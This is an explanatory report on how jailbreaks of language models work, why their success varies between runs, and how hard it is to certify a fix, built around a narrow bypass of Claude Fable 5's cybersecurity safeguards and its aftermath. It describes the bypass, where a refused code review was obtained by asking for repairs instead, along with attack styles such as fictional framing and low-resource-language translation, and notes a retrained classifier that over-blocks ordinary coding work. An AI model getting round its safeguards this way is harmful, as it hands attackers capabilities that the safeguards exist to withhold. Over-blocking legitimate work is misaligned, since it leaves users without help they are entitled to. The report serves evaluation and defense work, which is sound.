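# Can a jailbreak fix be certified when the attack works only some of the time?

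## How jailbreaks get past safeguards and why the results vary

A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, the measures its developer uses to prevent misuse. The models discussed here are large language models, which write text and computer code and can carry out tasks with software tools. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with breaking into a computer network, and add filters that block more. When outside researchers find and report a way around these safeguards, the developer attempts a fix, and someone has to check that it worked. That check can matter a great deal. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 after learning of one such bypass, and lifted them 18 days later, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

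Checking a fix is hard because many jailbreaks work only some of the time. Suppose a tester reports an attack that succeeds one time in ten. The developer retrains a filter, and the tester runs the attack twenty more times without success. This doesn't prove that the fix worked, because an attack with a one-in-ten success rate will sometimes fail twenty times in a row even if nothing has changed. The tester also hasn't tried a reworded version. To judge whether the attack is fixed, people need to know what the tester ran, which version of the system it ran against, and why the attack originally worked only one time in ten.

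### The layers a request passes through

A request to a commercial model goes through several safeguards. Access controls limit who can use the model. A classifier, usually a smaller, separate AI system, then scores the request and blocks it if it looks harmful. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to. A classifier also checks what the model writes. When one of Fable 5's classifiers flags something, the system passes the request to a weaker model, which answers instead. Developers call this a fallback. Finally, the company monitors past use for patterns of misuse. This happens too late to stop a particular answer, but it may expose someone who keeps trying.

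The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists much the same layers as common practice among the Forum's members, which are large AI developers. It adds an earlier one, which filters dangerous material out of the training data. The members combine layers because each has known weaknesses, and they test them separately and together because parts that work alone can still fail in combination.

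Classifiers provide much of the protection. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%. Classifiers also block harmless requests. Anthropic set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to fire on requests that are probably benign, a "safety margin" meant to catch more of the harmful ones. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Hacker News (2026), the fallback was used in under 5% of sessions at launch, including both correct and mistaken blocks.

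A successful jailbreak has to get through every layer that could stop the answer, so its success rate is the product of the rates at which it passes each one. In an invented example, an attack always passes the input classifier, the model answers it in one run out of five, and the output classifier misses half of those answers. The attack then works in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of runs. If the developer retrains the output classifier so that it misses only one answer in twenty, the rate drops to 1%, although the model still answers as often as before. If the developer later loosens that classifier because it annoys too many honest users, the rate rises again.

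Bypassing one layer of safeguards can also be mistaken for a full jailbreak. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak and pointed to its classifiers, as SecurityWeek reported in *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

Safeguards also aren't equally strong for every kind of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK's AI Security Institute, Xander Davies described one model that took the team about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. He attributed the difference to targeted investment by the developer, for instance in classifiers. A claim that a model "resists jailbreaks" therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of request.

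### Why the same prompt gives different results

The largest deliberate source of variation is the way a language model writes. It produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. With scores $z_1, z_2, \dots$ the probability of token $i$ is

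$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the developer or user chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, gives a toy example. A customer-support assistant can look up the order, escalate the case, ask a question, or deny the request, and these options have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, so the assistant denies the request about once in fifty runs. With the same scores, it denies the request roughly once in a thousand runs at temperature 0.5 and about once in thirteen at temperature 2. If the unlikely option were the opening of a harmful answer, the same attack on the same model could look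 nearly ineffective or fairly dangerous depending on the temperature.

A single different token near the start can also change the rest of the answer, because the model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already generated. If the first few words happen to begin a refusal, the model continues from that refusal.

An algorithm makes the draw pseudorandomly, so anyone who fixes its starting point (the seed), the model, the exact input and the computing conditions can replay a run token for token. A developer can do this in-house, but an outside tester controls very little of the setup.

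Answers can still differ at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation to the way servers group requests from many users into batches. The size of the batch affects the order of the additions and depends on how busy the server is, so a tester's result can depend very slightly on how many other people are using the service at the time. According to a forum summary of the post, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers.

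Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show where two such runs diverged. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the answers differed from that word on. They ran four models at temperature zero under twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. One small reasoning model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. On a larger set of problems, the same model's score varied by only about 1 point, so the 9-point figure is partly due to the first test being short.

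Rounding noise is unlikely to turn a firm refusal into a harmful answer, but it could well change the result of a jailbreak test in a case that was already close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the noise token by token and found a negligible effect on probabilities close to 0 or 1, but a significant one on those between 0.2 and 0.8. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports consistent results. Across thousands of answers from OpenAI's service with the seed fixed, differences were sparse and clustered at a few positions.

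The remaining sources of variation change the input or the system itself. In a conversation, the model works from everything said so far, including its own earlier replies. If its second reply differs between runs, the third message has a different context, so an attack spread over several messages is rarely the same twice. In agent tasks, where the model searches the web, runs code or queries a database, the results of those actions also become input, and web pages and databases change. Hydari and Iqbal point out that rerunning a task that uses live tools repeats the same experiment only if the tool results were recorded and are played back.

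Results also vary because providers update their systems. In a follow-up post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic warned that the classifiers "might change over time". In August 2026 the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests, as it reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). By then the fallback model had also changed, from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic announced that update, but a provider can also alter a model or its servers without telling anyone. More runs won't average out the effect of an update, because ten tries before it and ten after test two different systems, and their results shouldn't be added together. An attempt should therefore be defined as one run of an attack against one fixed version of the system.

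### One prompt many times, or many prompts once

A 10% success rate can mean that a tester sent the same text ten times and got through once, or that the tester wrote ten versions, sent each once, and found one that worked.

A hundred versions of an attack could average a 10% success rate because each works on a tenth of its runs, or because ten work every time and ninety never do. In the second case, a tester who picks one of the ninety could rerun it a thousand times without learning anything about the ten that always work. Rerunning a prompt measures only the randomness within that prompt, so measuring the variation between prompts requires testing new ones.

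Real models respond consistently to some harmful requests and inconsistently to others. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, running each request twenty times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model then labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different labels on different runs. The unstable requests were concentrated in certain topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, 89% of the requests about copyrighted text were unstable by Larsen's measure, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen guesses that training gives clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether copying a text counts as harm.

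As expected, higher temperatures made the results less stable, but they did not produce more harmful answers. For Llama, the share of requests whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, possibly because the text became less coherent.

The exact percentages probably don't carry over to a commercial system. The requests were plain ones with no jailbreak attached, the models were far smaller than Fable 5 and had no classifiers around them, and some of the flips occurred because the labelling model gave identical text different labels. The overall pattern, in which many prompts get consistent results and a band of others get mixed ones, seems more likely to carry over. The probabilities in the last section would produce this pattern, because results vary more for requests near the boundary than for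 those far from it.

### Breadth and reliability

People who work on safeguards also sort jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests, while a narrow, or non-universal, one unblocks a specific behaviour or a handful of requests. Anthropic ranks "minor" jailbreaks lowest because they reach only the probably harmless requests that are blocked as a safety margin, followed by narrow harmful jailbreaks and then universal ones. Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 as of 30 June 2026. The Hacker News reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for one in a bug bounty before that date.

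How much a jailbreak technique unlocks is separate from how often it works. Davies includes both when he describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe that someone can use "to consistently get out harmful, accurate information". That suits his team's concern with harmful projects that take many exchanges with a model, for which a recipe that keeps failing is a poor tool. But for judging a fix, it helps to score the two separately, as Anthropic does in its draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale has one score for breadth and another for how easily someone could turn the technique into a working attack, which takes into account the number of retries.

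All four combinations are possible. The following cases are hypothetical:

| | Works nearly every time | Works occasionally |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad** | One technique gets answers to almost any request about malware, intrusion or data theft on the first try | The same range of requests, but each gets through about one time in fifty |
| **Narrow** | A technique always gets the model to look for one type of software flaw, and does nothing for other requests | The same single type of flaw, but only one try in ten succeeds |

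Jailbreaks that work on many different requests, but only occasionally, are the easiest to misjudge because testers may not run enough attempts to see how broad they are. Suppose a tester tries such a technique ten times on each of five different requests. If it succeeds at a rate of one in fifty, the expected number of successes is one. The report will then describe a technique that worked once, on one request, and the developer will reasonably classify it as narrow.

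### The comparison with software bugs

A fix for an ordinary security bug is easier to check than a fix for a jailbreak. With an ordinary bug, the reporter supplies an input that makes the program misbehave, and it misbehaves on the developer's machine too. The developer finds the faulty line, changes it and runs the input again. One successful run is usually good evidence that the fix worked, because the same input would have triggered the fault every time before. The developer can also read the code and explain why the fault cannot recur in the same way.

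Some software bugs appear only when two parts of a program finish in a particular order, and they can disappear for weeks. Thinking Machines describes a milder problem of this kind. If a hundred processor cores each add a number to the same total, the order of the additions depends on which core finishes first. Because of rounding, a different order can give a different total, so the same program can give different results on the same data. Rerunning the program is a bad way to check a fix for either kind of bug. But in the addition example, an engineer can rewrite the program so that the additions always happen in a fixed order, and then argue from the code that the variation is gone.

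The behaviour a jailbreak exploits comes from billions of learned numbers in the model and more in the classifiers, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. Developers usually respond with further training, which shifts probabilities across many requests at once, including harmless ones. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. It also reported its June fix as a rate, saying the new classifier blocks the reported technique "in over 99% of cases".

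## The Claude Fable 5 bypass and its fix

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. (A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is code that uses it.) Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 went on general release, and its safeguards kept the public from using the underlying model's full hacking abilities.

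In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic's own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours trying to break them. They found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic still warned at launch that it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that people would find narrower ones.

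### From the Amazon report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a narrow bypass within two days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. It isn't clear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an unnamed source told Politico it had. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

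Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and provided no details.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get government approval before letting any foreign national use either model. US export rules treat giving a foreigner access as an export even when that person is in the United States, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

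### What the researchers had done

The most detailed public description of the Amazon report comes from Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security and a co-author of the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had sent her the report and asked for her opinion. Her account, Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, says that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to fix the code instead. With further manual work, they turned its output into scripts that test whether the fixes work.

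Anthropic's account sounds a little more serious. The company said the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. The two accounts may describe the same output, since a script that tests a repair often runs the attack that the repair should stop.

In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials made the far more serious claim that the workaround opened up the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Fox Business cited no evidence for this claim, which doesn't fit what Moussouris or Anthropic said the report contained.

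### What officials asked for

David Sacks, a co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's account the day after the shutdown. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. The administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the bypass, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything, and that the first call had been only a request to take the model down.

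Herrera and Nolan cited other press reports that the government wanted much more than a patch and was insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass. They added that many AI security experts know of no technical way to build such guardrails.

A developer would need different evidence to meet each of these demands. Withdrawing a model requires no test. Testers can check, up to a point, whether a patch blocks one reported technique. But no amount of testing could show that nobody will ever bypass a safeguard, because the next person may try something the testers didn't think of. None of these accounts includes a success rate that officials would have accepted as a fix, or a description of the test they wanted.

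By Sunday 14 June, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks, which reached an impasse two days later. On 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a shared way of judging how dangerous future jailbreaks are. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it had "worked with the US government to address risks", but the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to approve Fable 5's return, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 could return within days*.

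The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. According to Lutnick's account in The Lion's *Trump admin reportedly softening stance after row with AI giant*, Anthropic had pledged to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on rules and release plans, and to report malicious activity. These pledges don't include a limit on how often the bypass may still work.

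### The retrained classifier and the safety margin

Before the controls were lifted, Anthropic had trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in the Amazon report. It made four claims about the bypass and the fix:

- The new classifier blocks the specific technique that the Amazon researchers described in over 99% of cases.
- In a "very small fraction" of cases, the model may still provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.
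- Weaker models could do the same things. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models that Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration.
- The classifier flags harmless requests more often than before during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

The fourth claim follows from how Anthropic sets its classifiers. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests by how likely they are to be harmful. Some are plainly harmful, such as a request to build a chain of exploits. Others are ambiguous, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders make. The classifiers should block both groups, plus a band of probably harmless requests beyond them, called the safety margin. Classifiers make mistakes near their boundary, so Anthropic sets the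 boundary well inside the harmless range, where a mistake is less likely to let through something dangerous. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

Anthropic classifies the Amazon technique as a "minor" jailbreak, one that mostly stays within the safety margin but sometimes reaches ambiguous requests, and says that it gave access to routine defensive work. This classification is a judgement call, because Anthropic's illustration of the system uses finding vulnerabilities as its example of an ambiguous request, which is one step closer to harm than the safety margin.

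The margin also explains why the fix had a drawback. If the request that got through resembles requests programmers make every day, a classifier trained to block it will also block some of those.

When the new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to the fallback model, which was Opus 4.8 at the time. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The fix therefore doesn't necessarily keep anyone from getting the information in the Amazon report, though Opus 4.8 might also refuse the request. The fix does stop people from using this technique to apply Fable 5's greater ability to other code.

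### What "over 99%" leaves out

The figure changed in press coverage. CyberScoop reported that the new classifiers would block the technique "99.9%" of the time, leaving one success in a thousand attempts, whereas Anthropic's wording allows for almost one in a hundred.

Even the correct figure is hard to interpret, because Anthropic published very little about the test behind it. It left out:

- The number of attempts. A hundred attempts with no successes and ten thousand with fifty would both fit "over 99%", although the larger test pins down the true rate far more tightly.
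- The set of prompts. A "case" could be a rerun of one of Amazon's original prompts, the same request about a different piece of code, or a reworded request.
- The success criterion. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the technique, and also that the answers which get through lack useful detail. It doesn't say whether a vague answer counted as a success for the attacker, or who decided how much detail was too much.
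- Who ran the test. Anthropic worked on the response with the government and with Amazon, but it doesn't say whose test produced the figure.
- Whether the test included held-out variants, meaning altered forms of the attack that nobody used in building the fix. The claim covers "the specific technique", so there may have been none. In that case, the figure could mostly reflect how well the classifier learned the examples it was trained on.

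Anthropic's two posts and the press coverage also omit the technique's success rate before the fix, although the Amazon report may include it. Without that rate, nobody can tell how much the new classifier helped. If the technique used to work every time, the fix cut its success rate at least a hundredfold. If it worked one time in twenty, the improvement could be as small as fivefold. If it worked in only half a percent of attempts, the old classifier was already blocking it in over 99% of cases.

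The original bypass may not have been intermittent. Moussouris describes a model that refused one request and complied with another, and she doesn't mention repeated tries. The fix may have turned a reliable bypass into a rare one. A bypass that works less than 1% of the time is much harder to measure than one that always works, so a tester would need far more attempts to check the fix than the researchers needed to find the bypass.

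The best candidate for an independent check is testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so it had no obvious reason to flatter the company. But it doesn't appear to have published a statement of its own, and Anthropic's summary gives no numbers. The praise may well be a fair judgement of the safeguards overall, but it also covers the old ones, which the Amazon researchers had got past, so it doesn't show whether the repair worked against their technique.

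### Three readings of the same report

The government was mainly concerned that a safeguard had failed on an unusually capable model. Sacks argued that a bypass is serious if it lets someone operate a cyberweapon, and he noted that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. According to CyberScoop, officials also reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too. An unconfirmed Semafor report said officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak.

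Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't fully answer the government's concern. The Amazon researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted themselves, so it isn't surprising that several models could find them. Fable 5's advantage is in finding flaws that the weaker models miss, and Anthropic doesn't report trying the same technique on code with such flaws. If it had worked there, the bypass could have given users a capability that no other public model offered. An official who didn't know whether it would work could reasonably want the model offline until someone had checked. This is a reason for a pause long enough to run that test, but not for demanding safeguards that nobody can ever bypass.

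Anthropic pointed out that no developer can prevent every jailbreak. Narrow bypasses exist for every safeguard in use, so a government that recalled a model whenever someone found one would eventually recall every model. Anthropic said this standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It had designed Fable 5 on the assumption that some attacks would succeed. It aimed to keep those attacks narrow or make them very expensive to develop, and to catch them through monitoring, for which it had begun keeping customer data for 30 days. In Anthropic's view, the bypass made very little harm possible, and officials should have judged it on that basis.

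I think that, in general, not every bypass justifies a recall, but this argument depends on someone having measured how narrow the bypass is.

Anthropic based its view of this bypass on a demonstration and a report on a single technique. It said it understood that the government had been told of only one potential jailbreak. Axios, however, reported calls from at least five other companies, whose findings aren't public.

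Moussouris denied that there was a bypass. Defenders need to ask an AI system to repair the bugs in a file, explain why the repair matters and write tests that confirm it works, and in her view Fable 5 did that. She argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because a model that can't find a flaw can't repair it either, and that any attempt to block it would make the model worse for defence. Her view should be treated with some caution because Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, though she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department.

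The outcome partly supports her argument. Anthropic blocked the technique, if its figure is right, but it also reported more false alarms in ordinary coding work, which is the kind of damage she had predicted. Her argument is weakest on the first refusal. Anthropic had set Fable 5 to refuse security reviews of this kind, and the researchers got much the same information by asking for something else, so the safeguard didn't enforce the rule, whether or not the rule was sensible.

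Her reading also changes what the 99% figure means. If the request was legitimate, the new classifier is wrong each time it blocks the request, and "over 99%" is the rate at which it turns away defenders who ask for this kind of help. An official could count a blocked request as a success for the safeguard while a defender counted the same request as a false positive.

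## When an attempt counts as a success

A bypass that "works 5% of the time" could be a serious weakness in a model's safeguards or a very small one. To interpret the figure, a reader needs to know what it is a percentage of (attack runs, prompts or harmful goals), which prompts the testers used, how many tries they allowed for each, and what they accepted as a success.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) gives a real figure close to 5%. The study, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, first appeared in June 2026 with automated attacks on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and a later revision added Fable 5.1. The most successful attack on Fable 5 had a success rate of 5.02%, measured per harmful goal, and the study used 7,826 goals. For each goal, an attacking model tried a series of prompts and adjusted them based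 on Fable 5's replies. The study counts the whole series as one attempt, which succeeds if at least four of five grading models classify the result as harmful.

The same study also supports a much lower figure. Across four kinds of attack on Fable 5, 620 of 66,374 attempts succeeded, or 0.9%. Most attempts used fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, which almost never worked. Both percentages are correct, and someone could quote either as the jailbreak success rate for Fable 5.

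### From one try to many

Let $p_i$ be the chance that a single attempt with prompt $i$ succeeds against a fixed version of the system. Over $n$ prompts, the single-attempt success rate is the average of these chances:

$$\text{ASR}_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Many studies instead give the attacker $k$ tries per prompt and count the prompt as broken if any of them works. If the tries are independent, all of them fail with probability $(1-p_i)^k$, so the rate becomes

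$$\text{ASR}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Researchers call both of these the attack success rate, but they can differ enormously. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of a prompt that works 1% of the time. With 90 tries, the same prompt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published comparison that counted success over many tries for one attack and on a single try for another. It reported an 89% success rate for the new attack, which had 392 tries at each prompt, and 31% for the older one, which had one try with its final version. To see how much the extra tries could explain, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts from another study and sent each one, without a jailbreak, to a small Llama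 2 model 50 times at a high temperature. At least one try worked for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that other study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different grader.

Changing the number of tries can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that rewrites the request with one that wraps it in a fictional scenario. When the rewriting attack was allowed up to 25 replies from the model and the fictional one was allowed one, their success rates were 64% and 32%. When each was allowed at most five replies, the rates were 16% for the rewriting attack and 66% for the fictional one. The rewriting attack also had fewer starting points in the second test, so the number of replies may not explain the whole change.

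A before-and-after test of a fix can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a bypass works on 5% of single tries both before and after the fix. The reporter gives each prompt ten tries on the old version and finds that 40% of prompts succeed at least once. The developer then gives each prompt one try on the new version and measures 5%. The success rate appears to have fallen eightfold only because the developer used fewer tries.

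The system's settings also have to stay the same. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran one attack on one small Llama model under several reasonable set-ups. The success rate was 71% to 85% with a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's message) and 47% without one.

### Two ways to average 5%

A single-attempt success rate of 5% across 100 prompts can mean that each prompt works 5% of the time, or that five always work and the other 95 never do. The difference affects how to fix the bypass and how to retest it.

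| | Every prompt works 5% of the time | Five prompts always work, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with one try per prompt | 5% | 5% |
| Success rate with 20 tries per prompt | 64% | 5% |
| Chance that five prompts which worked before all fail on one rerun each, with no fix in place | 77% | 0% |

When five prompts always work, the developer can look for what they have in common and train a classifier to block it. Rerunning those five is a good test of whether the classifier blocks them. The tester should also try new prompts, because there may be others that always work. A small sample can easily miss such prompts. For example, a random sample of 20 of the original 100 prompts has a 32% chance of including none of the five.

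When every prompt works 5% of the time, the prompts that succeeded did so by chance. A classifier trained on them would learn features unrelated to their success. The developer has to lower the rate across the whole set, perhaps by adding another layer of safeguards, and then retest with many runs on many prompts. Rerunning only the earlier successes is nearly useless, since all five would probably fail even without a fix.

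To tell the two cases apart, testers have to run each prompt several times and keep the results for each one. Real models fall between the two. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts to Llama 2 models under 49 settings and collected 49 replies per prompt in each setting. The average single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to work, while others went from almost never working to working occasionally. The share of prompts that worked at least once in 49 tries therefore rose, which the average alone doesn't show.

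### Which prompts the testers used

Some of the prompts in jailbreak tests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 160 borrowed prompts without modifying them. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of first attempts were judged successful. One prompt asked about the subscription model of adult websites, which the relevant usage rules don't appear to forbid. Of the ten prompts about political activities, the researchers found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. A high success rate on such prompts is poor evidence that a model's safeguards are weak.

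A prompt set can also overrepresent one topic. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set.

Franco's attack goals range from writing malware to giving bad financial advice, and the 5.02% success rate is an average over all of them. The same attack on Fable 5 succeeded for 0.6% of the cybersecurity goals and 10.2% of the child-safety goals. The average is therefore far too high for an official worried about hacking and too low for one worried about child safety.

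Tests of a single reported bypass use narrower sets of prompts, but the choice still matters. Testers often report the version of an attack that worked best. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found, for two families of attack, that other versions succeeded on prompts where the best one had failed. A developer who retests with only the reported version would miss those successes.

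### Four meanings of success

The success criterion can change a result more than any of these choices. The loosest common criterion is that the model didn't refuse. A stricter one requires harmful content in the reply. Even stricter criteria may require the content to be correct, or to give the attacker something that weaker tools couldn't.

One criterion for success is that the model didn't refuse. A program can check this by searching the reply for phrases such as "I can't help with that", but a reply can easily pass without containing anything harmful. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages for which models have little training data, such as Zulu. Keyword search counted the attack as successful in 96.0% of cases, the highest rate of eight attacks, but a language model that graded the content counted only 2.7%, the lowest rate. The researchers read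 50 of the final replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

Keyword search can also mistake a successful jailbreak for a refusal. Franco read a sample of confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5.1 and found that roughly a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing. Some of these replies began with a refusal but then supplied what the attacker wanted.

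**The reply contains harmful content.** Souly and colleagues built a grader called StrongREJECT around this idea in 2024, after finding that many jailbreaks with high reported success rates produced vague or incoherent answers. A language model decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is. The score, from 0 to 1, is

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

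where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two ratings also run from 0 to 1. A specific, convincing answer that happens to be wrong can still get full marks.

**The content is correct.** This matters because jailbreaks can make models less competent. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on a model without safety training. That model would answer harmful requests anyway, so any drop in its scores had to come from worse answers. They also gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to reduce answer quality the most. Correctness is fairly easy to check for computer code, which a tester can run, but much harder to check for instructions that nobody can safely try.

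**The attacker gained something new.** To apply this criterion, testers have to give the same task to weaker models and see what they produce. A reply that counts as a success today may stop counting once a weaker public model can produce it, even if Fable 5's safeguards haven't changed.

Whether a fix passes can depend on what counts as a success, as an invented retest shows. A tester and a developer agree that the fix passes if none of 100 attempts succeeds. The safeguards block 99. In the remaining attempt, the model writes that it can't help attack the program, then names a real flaw in the code and provides a script to exploit it. The script contains a mistake and does nothing. A weaker public model finds the same flaw and writes a script that works.

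| Criterion | Did the attempt succeed? | Does the fix pass? |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal | No, because the reply contains a refusal phrase | Yes |
| Harmful content | Yes, because it names a flaw and tries to exploit it | No |
| Correct content | No if the script has to work, yes if finding the flaw is enough | Depends on the wording |
| Something weaker tools couldn't provide | No | Yes |

Anthropic used more than one of these criteria in its claims about the June fix. The 99% figure is the share of requests blocked, while the other claims concern the content of the remaining answers and what an attacker would gain from them. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others. Useless answers would make a low block rate less worrying, but even a 99% block rate would be less reassuring if the answers to the other 1% of requests contained working attacks that no weaker model could write.

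### How automated graders go wrong

Large tests produce far more replies than people can read, so a language model usually does the grading. It can record a false success, by marking a harmless reply as harmful, or it can miss a real success. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the grader catches, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. On average, the measured rate is

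$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

Two systems with the same true attack success rate can get different measured rates if the grader makes different errors on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true rate is 50% for both systems, and the grader judges about 80% of each system's replies correctly, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. It follows that the grader catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

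False successes become a bigger problem once a fix has made real ones rare. Suppose the true rate after a fix is 0.5%, and the grader catches 90% of successes but wrongly flags 2% of failures. The measured rate will be about 2.4%, and about four out of five recorded successes will be false. A tester can read the recorded successes and throw out the false ones. Missed successes are harder to find, because they are among thousands of replies graded as failures, which nobody has a reason to read.

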